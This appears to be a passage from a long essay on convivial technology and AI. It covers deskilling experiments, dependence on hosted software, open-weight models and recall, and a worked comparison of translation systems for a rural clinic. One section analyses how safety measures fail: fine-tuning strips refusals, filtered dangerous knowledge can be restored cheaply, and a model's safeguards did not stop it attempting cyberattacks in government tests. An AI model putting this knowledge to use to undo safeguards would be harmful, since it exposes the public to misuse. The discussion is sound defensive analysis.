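After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either group. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. The trial had no comparison group that never used the software, and the less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

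Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference between the two countries. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients during the months when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The weakening may therefore be temporary. If so, a one-day breakdown would come when doctors' unaided work is weakest, but a permanent withdrawal would do less harm than one would expect from the Polish figures. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

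By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with detection software later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

A better experiment would not be hard to design. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a checking tool to teams in random order, so that at any time some have used it for long periods and others not at all. Researchers would then take the tool away for controlled tests on comparable cases. Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, this would separate lost skill from changes in patients, effort or the time of year.

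### Students and programmers without their chatbot

The experienced doctors already had their skill. People who are still learning may never acquire it, and here researchers have run proper experiments.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with guardrails.

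GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, the classes without AI scored 32.1 out of 100. The classes that had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower, a relative drop of 17 per cent, and the GPT Tutor classes scored 0.4 points lower, which is no real difference. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented the harm, but students learned no more from practising with it than they would have from their books.

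The guards were a few paragraphs of instructions that told the model to give hints without revealing the answer. For each problem, teachers also supplied the correct solution and the mistakes students usually make. The guards therefore changed both how freely the model gave answers and how accurate it was, since GPT Base gave wrong answers about half the time. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* found little sign that those errors explained the poor exam results, and concluded that students had mostly used GPT Base as a "crutch". That is the more likely explanation, though settling the question would have required testing a version that freely gave correct answers. The students were poor judges of their own learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

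Adults who already know the basics of a trade can show the same effect. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to write two short programs with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could consult a chat assistant that would write the complete code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50 per cent for the developers with AI and 67 per cent for the others, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance, so on average they learned less and saved little time.

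*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assistance hurt people's unaided performance within fifteen minutes. Participants solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had had access to AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others. But the rules for excluding participants probably removed more weak solvers from the group without AI. The second experiment, with 585 people, fixed this by testing participants beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent.

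People are unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues think people with AI get used to immediate answers and give up sooner. The AI users skipped more problems in the first experiment, but in the second the difference was too small to be sure of. Participants lost no pay for skipping, so people with more at stake might have tried harder.

The strongest contrary result comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). At Middlebury College in the United States, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In half of the sessions, students could use AI, and an ordinary ChatGPT account was already open on the screen. On a test taken without AI right afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than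 the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their unaided essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) likewise reports no sign of harm after participants stopped using the AI, and a modest benefit for those with less education. But the follow-up came immediately and asked about the same task, so it measured people's memory of their answer more than their ability to solve a new problem.

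### Answers or explanations

These experiments differed in what people had to do for themselves. The Turkish students could finish an exercise by copying an answer, while the Middlebury students had to understand a subject and most often asked ChatGPT to explain something. Those with AI spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching than those without it.

The same contrast appears within the experiments. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers at work. Four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, close to the group without AI. Among Liu and colleagues' participants, people who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the last problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT draft their essays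 wrote better ones, but the improvement was gone a week later.

The evidence doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects a person's skill, because people chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for explanations may be keener to learn. Liu and colleagues' figures show that such differences can affect results. Participants who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89 per cent of the last problems, while people who never had it solved 77 per cent. Ignoring the AI can't have made the first group better at fractions, so they must have differed in some other way, even though the groups had scored about the same beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has a similar weakness. Making AI help cheaper led people to use it more. Those who used it did worse afterwards, but that finding compares people who had made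 different choices. Bastani and colleagues' comparison of two tutors is stronger evidence because the students did not choose which one they got.

A good result with AI is also a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who did better with AI tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.307 among 97 people. An employer who sees only the assisted work could promote the wrong person.

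Nobody has yet measured these effects across a whole profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but only in small groups, while records of how millions of people use AI don't show what they learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closest, with records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those on the rosters of two international contests. The paper suggests this is because qualifying for such contests requires real skill, which keeps out people who let AI do their practice.

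### Dependence without agency

Most of the systems in these experiments were tools, or close to it, by Karnofsky's definition. The colonoscopy software marked a spot, GPT Base replied in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin's assistant wrote code that the developer had to add to the program. None of them carried out a plan, so leaving the action to a person does not by itself protect that person's skill.

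This matters for tool AI in particular because its safety depends on the user. A bad recommendation does no harm if the user recognises it as bad, but that skill is the one most at risk. A doctor who works with detection software still steers the camera and removes the growths as often as before, but she gets less practice at spotting growths herself. Similarly, the developers with AI fell furthest behind at finding errors, the skill they would need to check the assistant's code. A user who can no longer tell good advice from bad still passes the action test, but her approval no longer protects against bad advice.

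Agents may well be worse for skills. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss when a system does the whole task, because even writing a question makes a person think about the problem. Their prediction is plausible, but their experiment did not include an agent. Non-agentic tools probably still erode skills, but more slowly.

GPT Base and GPT Tutor had the same agency, since both could only chat, but GPT Tutor had guards that limited how much of the student's thinking it would do. To protect skill, a designer therefore has to restrict a tool's answers as well as its actions, which makes the tool less convenient. A school can require students to use a restricted tool, but an adult with a deadline can open another chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI offer learning modes that explain more and do less of the work, but these help only people who choose them.

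The other obvious remedy is to practise without the tool. A hospital could switch off its detection software for one examination in five and compare the results. Measuring the results is as important as the practice. The US aviation authority recommended that pilots rely less on the autopilot to keep their flying skills, but *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that the authority encouraged practice without measuring it.

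### The personal computer

The personal computer began as an attempt to reduce dependence. Before it, most computer users shared a large machine that belonged to an institution, often through a terminal in another room or town. Lee Felsenstein belonged to the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of Californian hobbyists who wanted machines of their own. According to the essay *Convivial Computing*, he took from Illich the idea of tools made by and for a community of users.

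Felsenstein designed the Osborne 1, a portable computer that went on sale in 1981 with a word processor and a spreadsheet program on floppy disks. Its owner could write a letter with the computer connected only to a power socket. When the Osborne company went bankrupt in 1983, owners lost their source of new models and official repairs, but their machines and disks kept working.

In 1987 the computer scientists Gerhard Fischer and Andreas Lemke described what convivial computing would require of software. Users should be able to change a program at several levels, from making small adjustments to rebuilding it out of simple parts, but they shouldn't have to change anything. Most commercial software never met this demanding version of the change test, but its owners could keep it even if they couldn't alter it.

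Over the next decades, much of what people did on a personal computer moved back to machines they didn't own. Webmail and online documents put letters and files on a supplier's computers. In 2013 Adobe stopped developing new versions of its design programs for outright sale and offered them by subscription, so a designer who stops paying can no longer use them. Windows 11 Home, released in 2021, required an internet connection and a Microsoft account to set up a new machine.

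People had good reasons for each step. A file on a supplier's computers survives a stolen laptop, two colleagues can edit it at once, and security fixes arrive without anyone installing them. Hardware limits did not force the change, since a modern laptop is far more powerful than an Osborne 1. Anyone can still install a free operating system and a free word processor and work offline, so there is no radical monopoly over writing a letter. But someone whose employer keeps every document in an online service can't realistically make that choice alone.

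In terms of the four layers, the owner kept control of the machine while the infrastructure around it changed. A correct judgement of the personal computer in 1981 would have been wrong thirty years later. The same could happen to AI that runs at home. A program built around a local model may start sending difficult questions to a larger hosted one, as the AI features Apple introduced on its phones in 2024 do. Users will probably welcome the better answers and may not notice how much they depend on the larger model until the connection fails. They can check whether a local system still passes by disconnecting it from the internet once a year and trying to do a normal day's work.

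### When dependence is worth having

Nobody can be independent of everything, and few people would want to be. Even Illich approved of the telephone, which made callers depend on a network they could not run or repair. Refusing every such dependence would rule out piped water and modern medicine along with AI.

Calvo and Peters (2025), in *Convivial Conversational Agents*, base the reply on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. In this theory autonomy means acting willingly, so a person can hand over control and remain autonomous. They work on AI for dementia care. Someone with dementia who relies on a voice assistant to keep living at home may be freer than she would be in an institution. This seems right, but willingness is a good guide only when people know what they are giving up, and Bastani and colleagues' students did not realise that they had learned less.

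Some skills also stop being worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because the newer methods can deal with many of those complications too. This is one surgeon's recollection, and some complications may still require open surgery. It also leaves out the years in between, when a patient with a complication might still have needed someone with the old skill.

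Simple arithmetic shows when a fading skill is a fair price. Suppose software raises a doctor's detection rate by g points when it is running and lowers it by l points when it isn't, and that it runs for a share u of her examinations. Her average rate changes by

u × g − (1 − u) × l

If the software raises a doctor's detection rate by 8 points when it runs, and her lost skill lowers it by 6 points when it doesn't, then with the software running 95 per cent of the time she finds adenomas in 7.3 more examinations out of every hundred. Her patients would be worse off on average only if the software were unavailable more than half the time. But doctors like the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so nothing would offset any skill they lost.

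The average does not reflect two dangers. Failures can come all at once, as when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers for a week and every doctor is at her weakest on the same day. The software can also be wrong while it is running, and if nobody can tell, the estimate of g is unreliable. A hospital can guard against both without every doctor keeping every skill. A few people who regularly practise without the software could cover an outage and check the software's results, much as a village can keep its pump working by calling a mechanic from the next town. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who hopes that awareness of the problem will make people think about which skills to keep and which to outsource. But if doctors make that choice individually, each may reasonably outsource, and together they can leave a patient who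 distrusts the software with nobody to go to.

Illich's telephone met the conditions for acceptable dependence because callers noticed faults at once and could write a letter or visit in person instead. It meets them less well now. New York removed its last city-owned payphone in 2022, and many banks and public services expect customers to have a mobile phone. A spelling checker on a laptop meets the conditions because a missed error is rarely serious and anyone can look up a word. A clinic's dosing assistant meets them only if someone there still works out doses without it often enough to notice when it is wrong.

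## Comparing designs when the criteria conflict

A clinic that applies all four criteria may find that one system is easier to repair while another does the job better. It then has to decide how much each advantage is worth. Some supporters of appropriate technology saw little need for this step because they expected designs with one desirable quality to have the others as well.

### Clarke's list and Winner's objection

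Robin Clarke, of the British group Biotechnic Research and Development, drew up thirty-five criteria for "soft technology" and a matching list for "hard technology". Soft technology would use little energy, cause little pollution and rely on craft work. It would suit the local culture, be compatible with democratic politics, have safeguards against misuse and be understandable to everybody. In Clarke's view, the criteria "form a coherent system that can only be interpreted as a whole".

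The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, thought that any such list would fail because its aims might be incompatible. Justice, pursued far enough, may conflict with freedom, and a policy that suits the local culture may do nothing for democracy. His practical examples are more convincing. Wood-burning stoves are decentralised, since each household heats itself, but they badly polluted the air in some places where many people used them. In the list, Clarke favoured labour-intensive work and assumed that people would find it satisfying, but some of the worst sweatshops in history were labour-intensive.

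These examples prove less than Winner wanted. They show that a technology can have one of Clarke's qualities and lack another, but not that the two are incompatible. A cleaner stove can still heat a single house, and a workshop can employ many people and treat them well. Two aims conflict in a stronger sense if the feature that serves one also harms the other. Peter Morgan faced such a conflict when he redesigned the Zimbabwe Bush Pump. The narrower cylinder made the pump easier to repair but lifted less water with each stroke. A better design can often remove the weaker kind of conflict, but people have to choose between aims that conflict in the stronger sense.

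When the criteria conflict, which design to choose depends on the setting. Winner complained that "appropriate" means nothing until someone says what the technology should be appropriate to. In poor countries, that meant local conditions and needs, but in rich countries the movement's supporters thought the prevailing norms were the problem, so they had to say which norms should replace them.

### A narrow tool on Vetter's matrix

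Andrea Vetter's Matrix of Convivial Technology, the grid of four levels and five values, assesses different qualities separately, so a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another. The table shows four of the values, which Vetter calls dimensions, as Meyers (2024) describes them in *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*. For each, it gives one of Vetter's pairs of opposites.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a pair |
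|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | What the technology brings about between people | Creates distance / creates a shared experience |
| Access | Who can make or use it, where and how | Secret or patented / freely accessible knowledge |
| Adaptability | Whether people can use it independently or link it to other things | Repairable by experts / repairable by any skilled person |
| Bio-interaction | How it affects living things | Toxic waste / biodegradable waste |

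The fifth dimension, appropriateness, compares what goes into a technology with what comes out of it in a particular place.

Meyers asked whether AI could suit degrowth, a movement that wants society to stop depending on economic growth. Her test case was predictive maintenance. Sensors on a factory machine measure things such as temperature and power use, and a machine-learning model uses the readings to estimate when the machine will need repair. Supporters say this cuts waste because staff can catch a failing machine before it makes defective products.

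Vetter had developed the grid mainly from physical objects, so Meyers had to decide what counts as the "material" of an algorithm, and she chose the devices it needs. In her version, the materials level covers mining, processing and disposing of the raw materials in the sensors and servers, and the production level covers assembling those devices. Use covers all the work with data, from collecting it and training the model to issuing alerts. Infrastructure covers the factory's machines and the computing systems behind the algorithm. She tied the whole analysis to one application rather than judging appropriateness separately.

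Counting training as part of use makes sense for a factory that trains a model on its own sensor readings. For a clinic that downloads a finished model, training is part of production, in which the clinic has no say. Anyone comparing two completed grids has to check that both put training at the same level.

Meyers found three limits. The first was complexity, because only a handful of companies can make the chips, and many of the models are too opaque for factory workers to alter or repair. The second was environmental harm, including mining, electronic waste and heavy use of electricity. She also objected that the system only makes industry less harmful, whereas bio-interaction requires it to do something useful for nature. The third was the size of the infrastructure. Constant monitoring produces so much data that many firms rent computing from large cloud companies, which takes the data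 out of the workers' control.

These limits don't come from agency. Meyers judged a narrow tool that predicts a fault and leaves the repair to people, and it still conflicted with convivial values at all four levels. Making a system non-agentic can't remove problems that lie in mines, chip factories and data centres, though making it smaller may reduce them. Meyers thinks that complexity and environmental harm affect all machine learning, but affect simpler and smaller models less, and that not every application needs so much data.

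Her assessment probably makes the system look worse than it is. Her completed grid lists only the pairs on which the system falls short, and she doesn't compare it with what a factory would do otherwise, such as replacing parts on a fixed schedule whether or not they have worn out. Some of the fields also rule out too much. Meyers points out that a smartphone hides its workings behind a screen and so counts as "abstract" instead of "comprehensible". Every digital device fails that test, so it doesn't help in choosing between two of them.

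Meyers did not conclude that degrowth should reject machine learning. Illich had allowed a convivial society to keep some non-convivial tools, so she turned the failures into suggestions, such as using open-source models, having communities run computing services, and giving workers a say in whether to use the system. The innovation researcher Mario Pansera recommends a similar use of the matrix. In an interview with Vetter (2025), he called it "super detailed and also very difficult to put into practice", and said it was mainly useful for making people reflect. He also warned against dividing the world into convivial and non-convivial technologies. This is good advice for a discussion, but a clinic that can afford only one system still has to choose between the designs.

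### Open weights and recall

Clarke wanted technology that everyone could understand and that had safeguards against misuse. Open-weight models bring openness and safeguards into the stronger kind of conflict. A user can keep, alter and repair her copy of a model because the developer no longer controls it. For the same reason, the developer cannot withdraw a copy from someone who uses it to do harm. A remote switch that disabled every copy would make owners as dependent on the developer as GPT-4o's users were, and anyone able to alter the software could remove the switch.

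Once the public can download a model, nobody can roll back all the existing copies, according to the International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the developer also loses much of its ability to restrict access, monitor use and update safeguards.

How much this matters depends on what has gone wrong. If a model gives wrong doses, a clinic that hears about the fault will want to replace its copy, so the developer only needs a way to warn people. But if a model helps people attack computer systems, the most worrying users will keep it. Recall is therefore most valuable against deliberate misuse, which is also where the developer of an open-weight model has the least power.

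Misuse also weakens one of Schumacher's arguments for small scale, that one village's mistake stays small. This is true of a badly built pump, but someone running a dangerous model on her own computer can send copies to thousands of others in an afternoon.

Making a model non-agentic before release does little to solve the problem. Someone who downloads a model released only as a chatbot can turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program like OpenHands. Limits on what the model knows are harder to undo because they are in the weights.

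### Training without the dangerous material

Developers can try to create such limits by removing dangerous material from the training data. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. It announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at attacking software during the later stages of training, though nobody had set out to teach it this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the training tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of attacks on real software.

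| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 points that the model would otherwise have gained over K3. The effect was probably small partly because the removal came too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added. Ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve, probably also helps with finding weaknesses in programs.

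Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By this standard, a model can be quite dangerous as long as the best closed models are more so. The company also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting an organisation check old software that nobody has examined for years. Both arguments have some force, but an attacker may prefer the weaker model because nobody monitors a downloaded copy, whereas the supplier of a hosted model can watch for misuse and close an account. Training a model to refuse is not a reliable substitute for this monitoring. In an assessment of Kimi K3 published by NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in their tests.

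People who download a model can also try to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard this is on 6.9-billion-parameter models they had trained from scratch on data without texts about hazardous biology. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a warning list. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In the other version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back.

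The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter removed, while safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering also held up after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles, whereas the refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiment weakened after ordinary fine-tuning. This helps repairability, because owners can adapt a filtered model to their own work with less risk of undoing the safeguard.

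The protection has two serious gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt. Fine-tuning can also undo the filtering at little cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that doing this to O'Brien and colleagues' model would take less than $100 of computing, if the attacker already had suitable data and the skill to use it. In their own experiments, they trained protein models on data without viral proteins, and could then restore the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

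Developers can make this harder by training against the dangerous material as well as leaving it out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, once every 50 ordinary training steps, added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone.

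Twenty times as much was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01 per cent of the text in the original training. But the advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model, so it might be greater in the much larger models people use today. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, found a similar trend when comparing filtering with a method that removes knowledge after training. At 1.8 billion parameters, the most thorough kind of filtering took 13 times as much text to undo as that method did.

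Suppressing one subject can make a model worse at related subjects. Glarou and Jaggi's models also got worse at biology, though less so than at medicine. If a developer suppressed a dangerous part of biology, the model might also get worse at medicine and give a clinic worse answers.

Removing material from training makes misuse harder for people who lack the data or the skill, but it is a weak substitute for being able to recall the model. It would work best in a small model with one harmless job and little general ability to build on. A small translation model, for example, would be a poor starting point for building a dangerous system.

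### Three systems for a rural clinic

Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic often treats patients whose language she doesn't speak. The clinic can have one of three systems. The first is a small translation model on its own laptop. The second is a large hosted model that only answers questions and can translate when asked. The third is an open-weight agent on a local server, which can translate and also file notes and book appointments. This comparison judges the systems on translation between the nurse and her patients.

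The table scores each system from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The scores are illustrative and do not come from tests of real products. "Recall" means someone can withdraw a harmful version from everyone who has it.

| | Laptop translator | Hosted question-answerer | Local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User control | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Scale | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Repairability | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-dependence | 4 | 1 | 3 |
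| Capability at translation | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Recall | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The nurse decides when to use the laptop, and nobody else can change its model. The laptop scores below 5 on user control because she can't check a translation into a language she doesn't know. She also acts on each answer herself when she uses the hosted system, but the supplier can change or withdraw that system. The clinic can change or stop the agent, but the agent may file a wrong note before she sees it.

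On scale, the clinic can easily buy and run the laptop. It can afford the hosted system but can't run it itself, and it would probably have to share the server and a technician with its neighbours. The laptop does well on repairability because staff can test a translation model on old recordings and replace it if necessary. They can do the same with the agent, but they have much more to test. Unlike the hosted system, the laptop and the server keep working without an internet connection. The agent scores lower than the laptop on non-dependence because the clinic may come to rely on it for records and appointments too.

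The capability scores are the least certain. Large models usually translate better than small ones, but they may not for a language with few speakers and little written text. Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026), in *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*, mention the Te Hiku project, in which Māori people in New Zealand produced and governed their own language model. If the patients' community had a good model of its own, the laptop might score a 4 on capability.

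To combine the scores, the clinic can multiply each one by a weight that reflects its importance and add up the results. The next table shows how the average score changes with the weights.

| Weights | Laptop | Hosted | Agent | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four criteria only, equally | 4.25 | 2.00 | 2.75 | Laptop |
| All six rows equally | 3.33 | 3.00 | 2.67 | Laptop |
| Half on capability, a tenth on each other row | 2.80 | 3.80 | 3.20 | Hosted |
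| Half on recall, a tenth on each other row | 2.40 | 3.80 | 2.00 | Hosted |
| Half on non-dependence, half on capability | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 | Agent |

Each system comes first under some set of weights, so a clinic that started with a favourite could find weights to justify it. The last line describes a reasonable buyer who wants a capable system that no supplier can take away and cares about little else.

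The laptop scores highest on each of the four criteria, so it ranks first on them whatever their relative weights. The order of the other two can change with the weights, because the agent scores higher than the third design on every criterion except scale.

The agent also can't come first if the clinic gives the four criteria equal weights, whatever weights it gives capability and recall. Let m be the combined weight of the four criteria, k the weight of capability and w the weight of recall. The agent beats the laptop only if k > 0.75m, and beats the hosted system only if k + 4w < 0.75m. These conditions can't both be true. If the clinic gives recall no weight, the laptop comes first until capability makes up about 43 per cent of the total weight, and the hosted system comes first beyond that.

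The comparison so far mixes the effects of agency with the effects of hosting. To separate them, the clinic could run the agent's model on the same server without the program that lets it act. The model would translate just as well, since translating requires no other action, and the nurse would see every result before anything was done with it. This design would score higher than the agent on user control and no lower on anything else, so no choice of weights could put the agent ahead. If the job included filing notes and booking appointments, the agent would score higher on capability, and the ranking would again depend on the weights.

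### Minimum standards and who sets the weights

Weighted averages have a serious defect because they let a high score in one row make up for a disastrous score in another. If the laptop often mistranslates instructions about medicines, being easy to repair doesn't make it acceptable. Before giving any weights, the clinic should set minimum standards and drop every system that fails one. To test accuracy, someone who speaks both languages could check the translations of a hundred typical sentences, including some about doses. An internet connection that fails two days a week may rule out the hosted system. If only one system meets the minimum standards, the clinic doesn't need the weights.

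The recall row has a different problem. The laptop and the agent both score 1 because nobody can withdraw either model, but a stranger could do far more damage with a general agent than with a translator. The row would be more useful if it measured how well the public is protected against lasting misuse. On that measure, the laptop might score 4, the hosted system 5 and the agent 1. With half the weight still on this row, the new measure alone raises the laptop's average from 2.40 to 3.90, narrowly above the hosted system's unchanged 3.80.

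People at the clinic may also disagree about the weights. A manager might care most about cost and a nurse about being able to correct mistakes, while a patient mainly needs to be understood. Similar differences arise with a real tool studied by Ganapathy and colleagues, Commons Connect, an open-source AI system for planning ponds, wells and dams in Indian villages. Local organisations were trying it out with the help of "landscape stewards", usually young community members who gather information with their neighbours and deal with the village council. Ganapathy and colleagues list control of a system's design by the more advantaged group as one cause of unequal results. Letting only a manager set the weights can also lead to unequal results, so the clinic should ask patients before it buys anything.

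Even a clinic that consults everyone is in no position to decide about recall. Misuse would mostly harm strangers, so the clinic has little reason of its own to consider it. Its decision would also make almost no difference, because refusing to download a public model does not remove the other copies. Those who can act on this danger are the developer, before it publishes the weights, and any regulator with power over the release.

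## Why tools that met the criteria often went unused

The appropriate technology movement often designed tools for people who had not asked for any, whereas the clinic choosing between three translation systems already wants one. Many of the movement's designs had few users. Polak wrote in 2010 that, as far as he knew, only a handful had reached more than 10,000 of the people who needed them. Designers can't tell from a good score on control, scale, repairability and non-dependence whether anyone will buy a tool or still be using it three years later.

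### Four explanations

Polak blames the movement's leaders, whom he calls "well-intentioned tinkerers instead of hard-nosed entrepreneurs designing for the market". Around 1990 he sat on a plane next to a young engineer who was designing a frame for African farmers that could serve as a plough, a cultivator or a cart. When Polak asked what it would cost, the engineer had no idea but thought it an interesting question. Polak decided at once that the project would fail. He thinks designers have to start from a price that poor customers will pay.

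The first claim in this explanation is that the tools cost too much. The second is that selling a tool is the best way to test it, because people who spend their own money buy only what they value. A very cheap tool can still fail that test.

Winner, writing about the rich countries, thought the movement there had a mistaken theory of how society changes. In his view, its solar houses and windmills reflected the old American saying that if a man builds a better mousetrap, the world will make a path to his door. Their builders hoped that neighbours would copy them and that, if enough did, the country would not need nuclear power stations. Activists therefore produced manuals, catalogues and demonstration sites, but no strategy for dealing with the companies and government departments that controlled energy policy. They also rarely studied how the existing technologies had won, which might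 have shown them where a different choice had once been possible. Winner dates the movement's end to 4 November 1980, when Ronald Reagan won the US presidency and the movement lost its audience in Washington.

A simpler explanation is that many of the devices did not work well. Winner accepted this too. He recalled that visitors to demonstration sites often heard that the windmill was under repair and the solar collector would be running next week. Groups announced inventions as ready when the devices still needed long testing, and few groups finished developing, debugging and deploying one.

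Kelvin Willoughby, in *Technology Choice*, separated the movement's ideas from its practice. He thought choosing technology to fit its setting was sound, but that the movement had done it poorly. The distinction is useful, but it can excuse any failure, since a supporter can always say afterwards that the tool wasn't really appropriate. That claim can only be tested if someone defines a good fit before the project starts.

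The explanations overlap, but they lead one to expect different things.

| Explanation | Where tools should spread | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Price and market (Polak) | Where designers start from what users will pay | Cheap tools that people leave unused, or dear ones that they prefer |
| Organised power (Winner) | Where firms and governments help, or at least don't obstruct | Tools that spread without political help, or fail with plenty of it |
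| Unfinished devices | Where engineers have made the tool reliable | Thoroughly tested tools that users reject |
| Sound idea, weak practice (Willoughby) | Where somebody has matched the tool to local conditions | Well-matched tools that nobody wants |

### The wheeled toolcarrier

The frame that the engineer described to Polak was a wheeled toolcarrier. Oxen pull it, and the farmer attaches a plough or another implement, or a platform that turns it into a cart. *Perfected yet rejected* (1988), Paul Starkey's history of these machines, covers three decades of work in more than thirty countries. A German appropriate technology organisation published the book, so part of the movement was willing to publicise its own failures.

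Starkey summarised the results in a 2001 review for SSATP, a transport policy programme for sub-Saharan Africa. After the first toolcarriers appeared in Senegal in 1955, researchers on four continents developed more than 45 designs, and manufacturers made over 10,000 of the machines. No country adopted them successfully, and most farmers who received one abandoned it or used it only as a cart.

The toolcarrier did well on user control and non-dependence. The farmer decided when to use it, and his own oxen pulled it, so it needed no fuel. It failed on scale because it cost too much for a small farm. Polak was right about the price, but price was not the only problem. Indian projects offered subsidies of up to 80 per cent but distributed only 1,200 machines. According to SSATP, farmers also found the toolcarrier heavy, hard to turn and awkward to adjust, and they disliked changing it from one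 job to another. For about the same money, they could often buy a simple cart and several separate implements.

Toolcarriers worked very well on research stations, where fields, animals and operators were at their best. This is evidence against the idea that the devices were unfinished. A 1988 news item from the Technical Centre for Agricultural and Rural Cooperation, which took the same title as Starkey's book, called them "an engineering success, but a farming failure".

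Starkey adds that researchers kept telling one another the machines were succeeding, a cause that none of the four explanations covers. In 1982 the article *Animal Drawn Multi-Purpose Tool Carriers* called them economically and technically viable in dryland farming and said that a few West African countries had adopted them. In 1985 the subtitle of *Animal-Drawn Wheeled Tool Carrier* called the machine "an appropriate mechanization", though the paper said that until recently it had not saved farmers enough time to justify the expense. Starkey thinks the lessons were already visible in the 1960s. Project after project repeated the mistake because nobody had reported it, although Schumacher had argued that a mistake made on a small scale stays small.

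### Wooden carts and steel carts

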